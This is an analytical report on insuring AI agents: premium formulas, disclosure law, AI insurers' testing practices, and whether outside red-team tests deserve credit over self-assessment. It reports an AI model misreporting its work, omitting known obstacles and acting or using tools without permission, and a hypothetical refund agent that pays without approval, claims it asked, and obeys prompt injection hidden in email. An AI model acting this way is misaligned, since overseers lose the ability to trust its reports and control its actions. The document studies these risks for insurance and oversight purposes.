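| Severity | Cost of one incident | Incident data, the cost of similar incidents without AI, and red teaming for the upper end | $2,000 |
| Probability | Incidents per unit of use | Performance evaluations, until there is enough claims data | 1 in 100,000 conversations |
| Exposure | Amount of use | Usage records, or company size and revenue as a crude substitute | 2,000,000 conversations a year |
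| System specifications | Adjustment for features and safeguards that go with higher or lower risk, even if their exact effect is hard to measure | Application, audit and tests | 1.0, or 0.8 after good tests |
| Sector | Adjustment for the field in which the agent works | Comparison between industries | 1.2 |
| Accumulation loading | Addition for the danger that one cause produces many claims at once | Scenario models, with great uncertainty | 1.1 |
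| Profit margin | Share of the premium kept as profit | The insurer's choice | 10% |

The first three terms give 20 losses a year at $2,000 each, or $40,000. The sector and accumulation factors raise this to $52,800. Dividing by 0.9, so that profit is 10% of the premium, gives a premium of about $58,700. If good test results earn the airline a system factor of 0.8, the premium falls to about $46,900.

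The saving of about $11,700 wouldn't buy much testing. Even a $300,000 AAL-1 audit would pay for itself within a year only if the 20% discount applied to a premium of at least $1.5 million. The airline may still want a test to find faults, reassure its customers or get cover at all, but on these numbers the discount alone is a weak incentive.

Red-team results are harder to use in the formula than the table suggests. They show how large the worst loss could be, but the formula uses a single figure for severity, the average loss. To include the $500,000 refund fraud, the underwriter also has to guess how often it would happen. If she guesses a 2% chance each year, the fraud adds $10,000 to the expected loss, or $400 with the $20,000 cap. The 2% is little more than a guess, but the cap cuts the expected loss from this fraud by 96% whatever the true chance is. So she can use the finding to justify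 requiring the cap, even if she can't use it to set a precise price.

For frequency, Trout and colleagues say that the output of a performance evaluation resembles an actuarial table, but it is doubtful that an affordable test can support a rate as low as one in 100,000. Underwriters also risk double counting. If the evaluators ran the agent with its filters on, the failure rate already reflects them, and applying a system factor of 0.8 would credit the airline twice for the same filters.

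The formula has no separate term for expenses, such as the broker's commission, claims handling and the insurer's own testing. If those took 30% of the premium in the first example, the insurer would have to charge $88,000 instead of $58,700 to keep its 10% profit. The formula also has no separate term for uncertainty about the estimates. If the true failure rate were one in 50,000, expected losses would be $80,000 a year, well above the $58,700 premium. An underwriter who couldn't rule that out would have good reason to charge extra. A good outside test could reduce the extra charge by narrowing the range of plausible failure rates, even if her best estimate stayed the same. She could include both items in the existing factors, but then it would be hard to tell how much the test had changed the price.

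### Retesting and renewal

Besides the quarterly tests, Trout and colleagues want a full audit every year. They suggest two rounds with time for repairs in between, and want the insurer to help with the repairs. A company that fixes the faults keeps its certificate and terms, while one that doesn't may face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal.

An insurer usually can't reprice a one-year policy after a bad test result in month four unless the contract allows it. If the underwriter wants the quarterly tests to affect the current year's cover, she has to write that into the policy at the start, for instance by requiring the airline to repair critical faults within 30 days. Otherwise the tests are mainly evidence for the next renewal.

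She may also ask how much of each retest the airline will share. Trout and colleagues suggest rewarding policyholders who share at least summary scores, and giving "meaningfully lower premiums" to those who allow testers deeper access. A summary score would show whether the agent was getting better or worse, but not whether the testers had changed their methods since the last quarter.

### Disclosing bad findings

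The airline might consider commissioning two tests and submitting only the better one. The risk of doing so depends on which law governs the policy.

In the UK, the Insurance Act 2015 sets the rules for business insurance. Before the contract begins, the applicant must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to show a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision to take the risk or its choice of terms. If an airline's AI system has an unfixed fault that lets strangers collect refunds, that fault is almost certainly material, even if the application form has no question about it. The law treats the airline as knowing whatever its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. The airline also ought to know what a reasonable search would reveal,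 so it can't excuse leaving out the fault by saying that only its engineers had the report. The disclosure must be reasonably clear and accessible, so handing over thousands of pages of transcripts that contain the finding isn't enough.

If the airline withholds the finding deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can refuse all claims and keep the premium. For a less serious failure, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known:

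- If it would have declined the risk, it can refuse all claims but must return the premium.
- If it would have added an exclusion, the policy applies as though the exclusion were there.
- If it would have charged more, it can reduce each claim in proportion.

If the airline in the last case honestly overlooked a report that would have disqualified it from the 0.8 factor, it paid $46,900 when it should have paid $58,700, so the insurer can pay only 80% of each claim. On a $500,000 claim, the airline would lose $100,000 after saving $11,700.

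In the US, the duty to disclose varies by state. Outside marine insurance, courts generally don't expect an applicant to volunteer facts the insurer never asked about, unless the applicant conceals them in bad faith. The wording of the application form therefore matters more than in the UK. If the insurer asks only whether the airline has red-teamed its agent, the airline can truthfully answer yes without giving details, but if the insurer asks for every critical finding of the past twelve months, including those since repaired, the airline has to produce both reports. California is stricter on paper, because its Insurance Code requires each side to disclose material facts and lets an insurer rescind a policy even for unintentional concealment.

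Rescission cancels the policy from the beginning, so the insurer returns the premium and pays no claims. In New York, an insurer that rescinds over a false answer must show that it would not have issued the same policy had it known the truth. In Massachusetts, it must show that the applicant meant to deceive or that the misstated fact increased the risk of loss. US law generally has no equivalent of the UK's proportionate payment, so an honest but material error could cost an American airline the whole $500,000.

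The two countries also treat broken promises about safeguards differently. Suppose the policy requires the airline to keep its email filter on, and the airline switches it off in May. Under the UK Act, breaking such a promise, known as a warranty, suspends cover until the airline switches the filter back on. But the insurer can't use the breach to refuse a claim if the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that happened, such as a discount invented in the chat window. In New York, the insurer must show that the breach materially increased the risk of a loss the policy covers.

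Even a finding that the airline has disclosed can reduce a later payout. Professional liability and cyber policies in both countries commonly exclude claims arising from circumstances that the policyholder knew about before the policy's start date and could reasonably have expected to lead to a claim. The exclusion probably doesn't apply to a weakness that only testers have used, though this depends on the policy's wording. The insurer has a much stronger case for applying it if the logs show that real passengers had already used the weakness to collect refunds. The airline would benefit from written confirmation of how the policy treats each open finding.

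Commissioning the test through lawyers doesn't remove the problem, because in the US legal privilege protects communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts. An airline that knows about the refund fault can't deny knowing about it on the form. But an insurer that issues the policy with the bad report in its file will find it hard to argue later that it wasn't told about the fault.

Companies are still reluctant to share internal data because they worry that an insurer might use it against them in a coverage dispute, according to *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, a 2026 article by the consultant Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership. Proeve, who used to work at a cyber insurance firm, writes that insurers also have a reason not to look too closely, because an insurer that scans a client's network, finds a weakness and does nothing about it may face a negligence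 claim. He expects this risk to be greater for AI, where weaknesses are harder to define and often have no patch.

### What four AI insurers do

#### AIUC

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, comes closest to the process he and his colleagues recommend. It launched publicly in July 2025 with a plan to offer a standard, audits and insurance together (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). The standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements and 130 controls; 65 of the controls are mandatory, and the rest depend on what the agent does. These figures come from *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* by Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the AIUC-1 certificate.

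AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks. According to Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, it starts with choosing which agents to assess, typically the riskiest if a company has many. AIUC then looks for gaps in the policies, documents and safeguards, and works with the company to close them. It then attacks the live system, looking for hallucinations, prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. Finally, an auditor judges all the evidence against the standard. Sigman works for Schellman, the first authorised auditor. Schellman (2026) announced that it would collect the audit evidence and write the reports, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificates.

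Because the repairs come before the attacks, an underwriter would want to see the gap assessment as well as the test results.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests every quarter and a full audit every year, and AIUC may update the standard each quarter. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls that require outside parties to check for harmful or out-of-scope answers at least every three months. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises customers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. This advice is equally useful to underwriters. He also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. An underwriter therefore needs to match the certified agent to the one on the application.

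Much of the testing is automated. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports that each agent goes through about 5,000 trials, which AI helps run and analyse before people make the final check.

ElevenLabs was the first company with a policy based on the certificate, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. AIUC says the results enabled "leading insurers" to offer the policy, and Insurance Thought Leadership identifies Beazley as the insurer behind AIUC's cover. AIUC has claimed that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. The announcement by ElevenLabs omits the premium, deductible, exclusions and number of failed tests, so an outsider can't tell what effect any result had on the terms.

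It is also unclear how far the results apply to the more than three million agents that ElevenLabs' customers have built, because customers can give them different tasks and connect them to different systems. ElevenLabs says that an agent built on its platform is up to 75% of the way to certification, which leaves the customer with work to do. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified its agent in four weeks, and Limebear reports that setting up the tests took less than two hours of its engineers' time. That is encouraging for smaller firms, but it may also mean that the tests relied more on standard scenarios than on the particular business, though this isn't clear from the published account.

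AIUC is an outside tester for ElevenLabs, but it also sells the insurance, so it has a conflict of interest and isn't strictly independent.

#### Armilla

Armilla AI also combines testing and insurance. It is a managing general agent, a firm that selects and prices risks for the insurers that pay the claims. According to a profile published by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, Armilla bases its underwriting on independent model evaluations and audits. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. Armilla launched its standalone liability policy in April 2025, and each policy includes an "independent AI system certification", according to FF News.

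According to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*, the policy covers an AI system's failure to perform as intended, including serious errors or hallucinations that lead to damages. The evaluation done before cover begins therefore matters for claims as well as pricing. If the insurer and the airline agree beforehand how often the refund agent gets a fare wrong, they can later use that rate to judge whether it underperformed.

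Armilla has also sold performance warranties. On Armilla AI's own page, *AI Insurance*, a client describes hiring Armilla to audit a risk assessment tool for a bid to a large financial technology company. The client valued that Armilla, unlike other auditors, would guarantee the tool's performance figures. A tester that pays when its assessment is wrong has a reason to be careful, but it also has a product to sell to the company it assesses.

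#### Munich Re

Munich Re launched aiSure at the end of 2018 but drew few buyers at first, according to Banham (2022), in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*. Demand grew as more companies adopted AI, and in 2021 the insurer formed a dedicated team. One version of aiSure backs the guarantees AI suppliers give their customers, and another covers a company's own models. Munich Re gives the example of a regional bank that wants a model to value properties for mortgages. The insurer reviews the model and then covers losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made.

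This is much closer to performance evaluation than to red teaming. Munich Re describes the cover as suited to frequent, low-severity losses from unexpected errors in daily use, so it needs to know how often the model is wrong and by how much. A red team that tricked the valuation model with a forged floor plan would tell the insurer little about the model's usual accuracy. Munich Re has also worked with the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, which develops methods for testing AI systems independently.

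#### Testudo

Testudo starts from court cases instead of tests. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that it bases its underwriting on data about AI litigation, though the dataset is still thin. According to S&P Global, it covers companies whose generative AI causes harm. Insurance Times quotes a Lloyd's executive who credits it with bringing new data and a "unique underwriting approach" to the market. Litigation data can show which uses attract lawsuits and perhaps what those lawsuits cost. Testudo would need information from the applicant to distinguish the airline's refund agent from a more careless competitor's. Its chief executive told S&P Global that the startups entering this market "all have a different approach", which seems true of these four.

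### How common testing is

Most technology companies buy their cover elsewhere. They can get professional liability insurance from Vouch, Hartford or Hiscox with an AI clause added, and Insurance Thought Leadership reports that the premium depends on revenue, headcount, sector and past claims, as it would for payroll software. Nobody evaluates how the model behaves. If the airline's supplier of chat software bought such a policy, a red team report would normally affect the price only if it was bad and the law or the application form required the supplier to disclose it.

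Some insurers fall between these policies and full testing. Cowbell added AI-specific factors to its cyber risk ratings in July 2026. Proeve writes that most underwriters who look at AI examine governance, meaning who approves a deployment and how staff supervise it. He calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial" and says he has seen no public demonstration of the full chain from a test result to a price. He advises insurers for a living and argues for a new independent measurement service, so he may be inclined to stress what is missing. But nothing AIUC, Armilla, Munich Re or Testudo has made public clearly contradicts him.

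*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, recommends that governments license independent verification organisations and speed up work on the standards those organisations would check against. That could make outside reports easier to compare, though underwriters would still need claims data to learn what a good result is worth.

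### Discounts for good results

Older kinds of insurance suggest how large a reward could be. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering safety reports, and that cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% to companies that demonstrate excellent security, such as multi-factor authentication and reliable backups. Discounts of those sizes would be worth about $23,500 and $14,700 on the $58,700 premium.

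The nuclear differential reflects what engineers found at the plant, and insurers give the cyber discount for certain safeguards, however the applicant demonstrates them. Neither figure therefore isolates the value of independent testing. A company that earned the 25% discount by filling in a questionnaire would look the same in these numbers as one that earned it through an outside test. To measure what the outside report adds, an insurer would have to quote for two companies with the same safeguards, only one of which had been independently tested.

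US property insurance has a more formal system. The Insurance Services Office scores a community's fire protection on a scale from 0 to 105.5, and property insurers charge lower premiums where the score is better. Trout and colleagues imagine a similar score for AI agents, based on safeguards, monitoring, governance and stress tests. But fire insurers can check their scores against long claims records, which AI insurers don't have yet.

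No AI insurer appears to have published a discount for independent testing. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman in 2025 that systems which pass the AIUC-1 audit could get better terms, much as drivers pay less for a car with airbags, but he gave no figure. Such discounts may exist in private quotes. Specialist policies in the US often come from "surplus lines" insurers, which generally don't have to file their rates with state regulators, so outsiders would be unlikely to see one. For now, the clearest benefit AIUC advertises is access to cover. Kvist says insurers are offering AI-specific policies "to those who earn it", and a company that fails the audit presumably isn't offered the same policy at a higher price.

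## The case for crediting outside testing over self-assessment

An applicant for AI insurance knows more about its system than the insurer does, and it gains if the insurer believes the system is safe. Most of the argument for giving extra weight to an outside test follows from this. For example, an airline's engineers may know that its AI refund agent obeyed an instruction hidden in an email last month, and the airline will probably pay a lower premium if the underwriter doesn't find out.

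A self-assessment can mislead an insurer even when the applicant is honest. For example, a risk manager completing the application may think the agent's filter checks every message when it checks only the chat window. Trout and colleagues write that policyholders often answer questionnaires incorrectly, through honest misunderstanding or deliberate misrepresentation, and that this gives audits and certification an inherent advantage. They also object to yes-or-no questions. An airline whose filter stops 40% of attacks and one whose filter stops 99% can both truthfully say they have a filter.

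Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' leading models, which were similar in ability and age. The results varied dramatically, apparently because some companies had much better safeguards. An insurer that asked those companies whether they had safeguards against copying would probably have received the same answer from all of them.

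### How good risks leave the market

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) illustrates the underlying problem with secondhand cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will offer only an average price. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer still less. Akerlof thought older Americans had trouble buying health insurance for a similar reason.

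Suppose that half the applicants for AI insurance have expected losses of $20,000 a year, half have expected losses of $100,000, and the insurer can't tell them apart. Leaving aside expenses and profit, it has to charge everyone $60,000 to break even. A safe firm will pay more than its expected loss for the security of cover, but suppose it will pay at most $55,000. The safe firms then leave, and the insurer has to raise its price to $100,000 because only risky customers remain. The safe firms go uninsured, even though they would have bought cover at $30,000 and the insurer would have made money on them at that price.

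Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976) that insurers can sometimes separate the two groups without testing anyone, by offering a choice between full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one. A risky firm picks full cover because it would have to pay the uncovered part of a loss more often, while a safe firm picks partial cover. The insurer learns which firm is which, but the safe firm ends up with less cover than it wants. If there are few enough risky firms, the model has no stable outcome. Under this approach, the airline would accept a large retention to show its confidence in the refund agent. An outside test might be a cheaper way to show the same thing.

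In Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), employers can use education to identify able workers even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able workers find it easier to get. If a degree took everyone the same effort, employers would learn nothing from it. Similarly, a risky firm can answer "yes" on an application form about as easily as a safe one, though a false answer may cause it trouble if there is a claim. Passing a demanding test should be easier for the safe firm, because it has already built the safeguards.

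### How much better a test has to be

Suppose 100 safe firms and 100 risky ones apply for coverage. The insurer asks each whether its safeguards are adequate and covers only those that say yes. All of the safe firms say yes, and so do 95 of the risky ones. The average expected loss among these 195 firms is (100 × $20,000 + 95 × $100,000) ÷ 195, or about $59,000. Asking the question lowers the price by about $1,000, which is too little to keep the safe firms from leaving.

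Now suppose the insurer requires an outside test that 90% of safe firms and 30% of risky firms pass. The average expected loss among firms that pass is (90 × $20,000 + 30 × $100,000) ÷ 120, or $40,000. Even if each firm pays $10,000 for its test, the total is $50,000 and the safe firms stay.

| What the insurer requires | Safe firms that pass | Risky firms that pass | Expected loss among those that pass | With the cost of the check | Do safe firms stay? |
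| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | $60,000 | $60,000 | No |
| A "yes" on a form | 100% | 95% | $59,000 | $59,000 | No |
| An outside test | 90% | 30% | $40,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| The better of two outside tests | 99% | 51% | $47,200 | At least $57,200 | No |

In the last row, applicants can take the test twice and submit only the better result. If the two results are independent, a risky firm's chance of passing at least once rises from 30% to 51%, which is enough to drive the safe firms out again.

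A safe firm also has to allow for its 10% chance of failing. If it passes, it pays $40,000 for a policy it values at $55,000, a gain of $15,000. Because it passes nine times out of ten, its average gain is $13,500, which is still more than the $10,000 fee.

A more expensive test can work better because it can deter risky firms. At $10,000, a risky firm will take the test, because a 30% chance of paying $40,000 instead of $100,000 is worth $18,000 to it. Suppose the test cost $25,000 instead. If only safe firms took it, the insurer could charge those that passed $20,000. A risky firm would then have a 30% chance of saving $80,000, which is worth $24,000, so it would not take the test. A safe firm that passed would pay $45,000 in all, less than it paid with the cheaper test. The margin is thin, and the example assumes that firms know their own odds, but it illustrates Spence's point that a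 signal's cost can be part of what makes it credible. Unlike the degree in Spence's model, which has no value beyond signaling, a red team test also shows the firm which faults to fix.

These results depend on the gap between the pass rates, not on whether the tester comes from outside. An outside test that 95% of risky firms passed would be no better than the form and would cost $10,000 more. An internal test with pass rates of 90% and 30% would be worth as much to the insurer as the outside one, if the applicant could not edit or withhold the result. Even the form would be enough if a quarter of the risky firms answered no, since the price would then fall to about $54,300 with no fee to add.

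People who favour outside tests expect the pass rates of safe and risky firms to differ more on those tests than on self-assessments, because a risky firm has complete control over its answers on a form and much less over what a tester finds. It still has some control through the test's scope and its choice of tester, who may want to be hired again. An insurer could learn the real pass rates of safe and risky firms only by following the claims of tested policyholders for years.

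### Cancelling the policy after a false answer

Checking applicants' answers works better than taking them at their word and cancelling the policy of any that turn out to have answered falsely. The latter approach costs nothing until there is a claim, and the threat should deter some lies, but a dispute in Illinois over multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, shows its weakness.

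International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer with about 150 employees, bought a $1 million cyber policy from Travelers that began on 4 April 2022. In May, criminals broke into one of ICS's servers and installed ransomware. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), this was apparently the company's second such attack in two years. Travelers investigated the claim and sued on 6 July to cancel the policy. According to Health-ISAC's security newsletter *Hacking Healthcare* (2022), Travelers said in its complaint that ICS's chief executive had signed an application and a separate attestation confirming multi-factor authentication for remote email and administrators' accounts. Travelers alleged that ICS used it only on its firewall.

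On 26 August the two sides asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception", according to filings quoted by Insurance Journal (2022). They agreed that the policy would not cover "any person or entity" for past, present or future claims, and each side paid its own costs. Because they settled, no court ruled on whether ICS's answers were false.

Travelers might have had trouble proving it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Misrepresentations and false warranties*, a section of the state's insurance code, allows an insurer to cancel over a false statement in a written application if the applicant meant to deceive or if the statement materially affected the insurer's decision or the risk. Health-ISAC thought Travelers appeared to have a strong case, but the law firm Taft was less sure. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* notes that the question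 on the application never mentioned servers. The attestation did, but an employee who needs a security badge to enter the server room and a password to log in has arguably used two factors. The chief executive had also certified the answers only to the best of his knowledge and belief, so Taft argues that Illinois case law would have required Travelers to prove he knew they were wrong.

The harm from the false statement can also be hard to prove. The law firm Traub Lieberman describes a case where an Illinois driver left a Ford off his car insurance application. Including it would have raised his premium by 35%, but the court refused to let the insurer cancel the policy because the insurer had offered no evidence that the omission increased the risk. An AI insurer would find such evidence harder to produce, since it has few claims to show that agents without a certain filter cause more losses.

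The insurer would also have more trouble showing that the airline's answer was false. Whether ICS's server required a second factor was a yes-or-no question. But if the airline states that its agent is "protected against prompt injection" and a passenger then uses a hidden instruction to steal a refund, the airline can reply that the protection existed and one attack got through.

Cancellation also comes too late for anyone who was relying on the policy. The Illinois Supreme Court's *Illinois State Bar Ass'n Mutual Insurance Co. v. Law Office of Tuzzolino* (2015) concerned a two-man law firm where a lawyer named Tuzzolino had allegedly mishandled a client's case and promised him $670,000 that he never paid. According to Justia's summary, *Ill. State Bar Ass'n Mut. Ins. Co. v. Law Office of Tuzzolino*, Tuzzolino then renewed the firm's malpractice insurance and answered "no" when the insurer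 asked whether anyone at the firm knew of anything that might lead to a claim. His partner found out about a month later and reported it. The court let the insurer cancel the partner's cover too, although he had done nothing wrong. According to the Illinois Supreme Court, the client had joined the partner in appealing against the cancellation. He presumably wanted an insurer there to pay him.

A passenger whose booking details leaked would be in a similar position if the airline's insurer cancelled. She could still sue the airline, but whether she got paid might depend on how much money it had. A safe and honest airline would have reason to worry too, because in Illinois a misrepresentation can void a policy "even if innocently made", according to a court opinion on FindLaw about a life insurance application that left out a cancer diagnosis. A policy is worth less to a careful buyer the more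 easily the insurer can cancel it over a mistake.

An auditor could have settled the matter in March by trying to log in to one of ICS's servers as an administrator, before Travelers had issued the policy and before either side had a reason to argue about what a question meant. Dark Reading, a cybersecurity news site, suggested that the case might change how underwriters treat applicants' own statements about their security. But one case can't show how often such statements are wrong.

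### Care after the policy begins

Outside testing may affect how carefully policyholders behave once they are insured, as well as who buys the insurance (adverse selection). Suppose a better email filter would cost the airline $15,000 a year and reduce its expected losses by $40,000. Without insurance, the airline would buy the filter. If a policy pays 90% of its losses, the airline saves only $4,000 by installing the filter, so it may not bother, a problem known as moral hazard. The insurer can then expect to pay $36,000 more in claims. If the insurer can verify the filter and takes more than $11,000 off the premium, the airline comes out ahead by buying it, and the insurer can still keep most of the saving.

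A single test before cover begins helps sort applicants but does little to influence their behaviour afterwards, since the airline could pass and then switch the filter off. That is another argument for quarterly retests, as long as the results affect the policy's terms.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management instead of excluding*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, proposes making good risk management, including adversarial testing, a condition of full cover. It cites the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. Insurers had guaranteed complex mortgage securities that they couldn't properly assess, and the article argues that they contributed to the failure by not demanding more transparency. The example supports outside checks less than it seems to, because those securities also carried ratings from outside agencies, which the issuers paid.

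Researchers disagree about whether insurers' demands make policyholders safer in practice. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical about cyber insurance. One reason is that crime insurance can encourage criminals, who may demand more if they know an insurer will pay, and testing the victim's systems doesn't remove that incentive. As counter-evidence, Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that insurance made firms much more careless. But firms that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful to begin with, and the comparison can't separate the effect of outside tests from that of questionnaires, advice or higher premiums.

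### Boilers and electrical equipment

Insurers have had to assess unfamiliar machines before, including steam boilers in nineteenth-century factories. Boilers exploded often enough that owners wanted insurance, but an insurer could not judge a boiler from its owner's description. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors could look for corrosion and faulty safety valves that an owner might have missed, or ignored because repairs meant stopping the factory. Repeated inspections also gave owners a reason to maintain their boilers.

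Trout and colleagues report that injury rates among workers across industry as a whole fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. They give some of the credit to insurers' inspectors and safety engineers, and some to better technology. The fall also came after the law had clarified employers' liability and required them to insure their workers, so it is hard to tell how much inspection contributed.

Underwriters Laboratories tested electrical products instead of the owner's premises, so property insurers did not have to examine the wiring of every appliance their policyholders owned. Trout and colleagues describe how one of its standards spread. In 1995, the laboratory investigated a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous arcing. It issued a standard for the device in late 1996, and the US electrical code required the device from 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent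 half or more of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell roughly 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though some of that drop probably has other causes, such as the replacement of old wiring.

An appliance maker can send one toaster to a laboratory and then sell a million identical ones, but the airline's agent keeps changing. Trout and colleagues accept that this makes the comparison with electrical equipment imperfect, and they also want standards for agents to change much faster. Four years from first investigation to legal requirement was quick for a household safety device but would be very slow for an AI agent.

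These precedents also support checking an applicant's claims more than they support having an independent tester do it. Hartford's boiler inspectors worked for the insurer, and Underwriters Laboratories relied on insurers' money in its early years. In both cases, insurers wanted accurate results because they would pay for the losses. An independent tester hired by the airline doesn't have that reason to be careful, though it may have others.

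### Reputation and liability

A company may object that it already has every reason to test its system honestly. If the refund agent leaks bookings, the airline loses customers and may lose a lawsuit, and even a generous policy won't restore its reputation. Some evidence supports this objection. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. A large, well-known airline with a high retention probably tests more thoroughly than a small, little-known company, and an underwriter could reasonably give the airline's internal results more credit.

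But a company with good reason to be careful may still not tell its insurer everything. An airline that fears bad publicity may work hard both to fix its agent and to keep the faults quiet. Concern for reputation doesn't solve Akerlof's problem unless the underwriter can see which applicants have acted on it. ICS had apparently already suffered one ransomware attack, so it knew what another could cost. If the complaint was accurate, it still left its servers without multi-factor authentication, and its chief executive still signed the attestation.

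A startup with $5 million in assets can't lose more than $5 million, even if its agent causes $50 million of harm, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Insurance then reduces the startup's own share of the loss.

Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, doubts that companies' own incentives have been enough to make them address AI's risks. She notes that businesses rushed to adopt generative AI despite complaints about invented answers going back to 2022, and that research institutes' calls for third-party validation had little effect. She expects companies to take such checks more seriously if insurers refuse to cover AI without them. Her evidence that companies neglected the risks is thin. She cites a McKinsey finding that 92% of companies planned to invest more in generative AI, but a company can do that and still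 test it carefully. Her argument about insurers is stronger, because an insurer can make a check a condition of cover, while a research institute can only recommend it.

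## The case for self-assessment, insurers' own checks and monitoring

An insurer that makes a check a condition of cover can ask for an outside red team. It could also rely on what the airline's own staff know, run its own tests on the refund agent, or monitor the agent's behaviour all year. Each of these alternatives can turn up facts that a two-week red-team engagement would miss.

### What insiders know

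Suppose the airline runs twelve AI agents and pays a red team to attack one. Its own staff can list all twelve, along with the data each one reads, the payments it can make and who approves those payments. They may also know that the refund limit rose from $200 to $500 in June to shorten a queue, or that the head of AI risk can't switch an agent off without asking the sales department. Testers might eventually discover some of this, but asking the staff is quicker.

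Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask about access rights, version control, incident logs, near misses and how often staff override the agent. Insiders can also explain these figures. If staff approve 998 of every 1,000 refunds that the agent proposes, the agent may be very accurate or the staff may have stopped reading the requests, and their supervisor probably knows which. Trout and colleagues suspect that some of the most useful information is about the people in charge, including their powers and track record. An attack on the agent would reveal little about them.

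Records of past failures are perhaps the best argument for self-assessment. A year's incident log covers a million conversations with real passengers, while a red team might make a few hundred attempts on dummy bookings. If the log shows that the agent twice sent an itinerary to the wrong person, the underwriter learns of a failure in ordinary use that the red team might never reproduce.

A form is also cheap, and because every applicant answers the same questions, an underwriter can compare the answers. Signed answers also have legal consequences. The dispute between Travelers and ICS showed how hard it can be to enforce an answer to a loosely worded question, but insurers can write better questions. An insurer and an applicant could disagree about what "Is the agent protected against prompt injection?" means. If the form instead asks "What is the largest refund the agent can pay without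 staff approval?", the claims adjuster can compare the stated amount with the payment records after a loss. Whoever signs the form may also check the amount with the engineers first.

A governance review goes further than a form, but a well-run company can still have an unreliable agent. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires companies to test reliability but sets no passing score and doesn't mention hallucinations, according to Trout and colleagues. (Trout's employer sells a competing standard.) Joerg Proeve, in Insurance Thought Leadership, also doubts that governance review is enough. He recalls that cyber insurers relied on it for years while applicants claimed to have multi-factor authentication and, by his rough account, half the time hadn't set it up properly. Insurers started verifying the answers only when the ransomware wave of 2020 and 2021 forced them to.

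### When internal tests stop a release

Internal tests are easy to distrust because a company can ignore or hide a bad result. OpenAI did neither on 28 September 2026, when it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems its own researchers had found. It had planned to launch the model in October.

Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. But it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding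 "laziness". An insurer would care about both faults in the airline's agent, which might pay a refund without approval and then report that it had asked.

OpenAI cancelled its planned launch a day before its annual developer conference, while competing with Anthropic for those developers. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

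An underwriter could reasonably give more weight to an internal result that a company acted on at its own expense than to one it merely reports. This is close to Spence's point about signals, since a careless company would be less willing to delay a release. She could ask the airline when its tests last held one up, and request the dated test record and a note of what changed, which are harder to make up than a "yes" on a form.

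But one disclosed case can't show how often companies act this way. Outsiders know about GPT-6.1 because OpenAI shelved it. If other internal tests had found similar faults and managers had released the models anyway, the public might never have heard about them. To estimate a rate, a researcher would need every serious internal finding, including those that managers overruled. The circumstances were also unusual. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models the week before, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A company under less scrutiny might have released the model.

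OpenAI also set the standard and decided whether the model had met it. Its system card for GPT-6.2, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That sounds related to one of the faults in GPT-6.1, but an outsider can't tell from that sentence how close GPT-6.2 came to the level that ruled out GPT-6.1.

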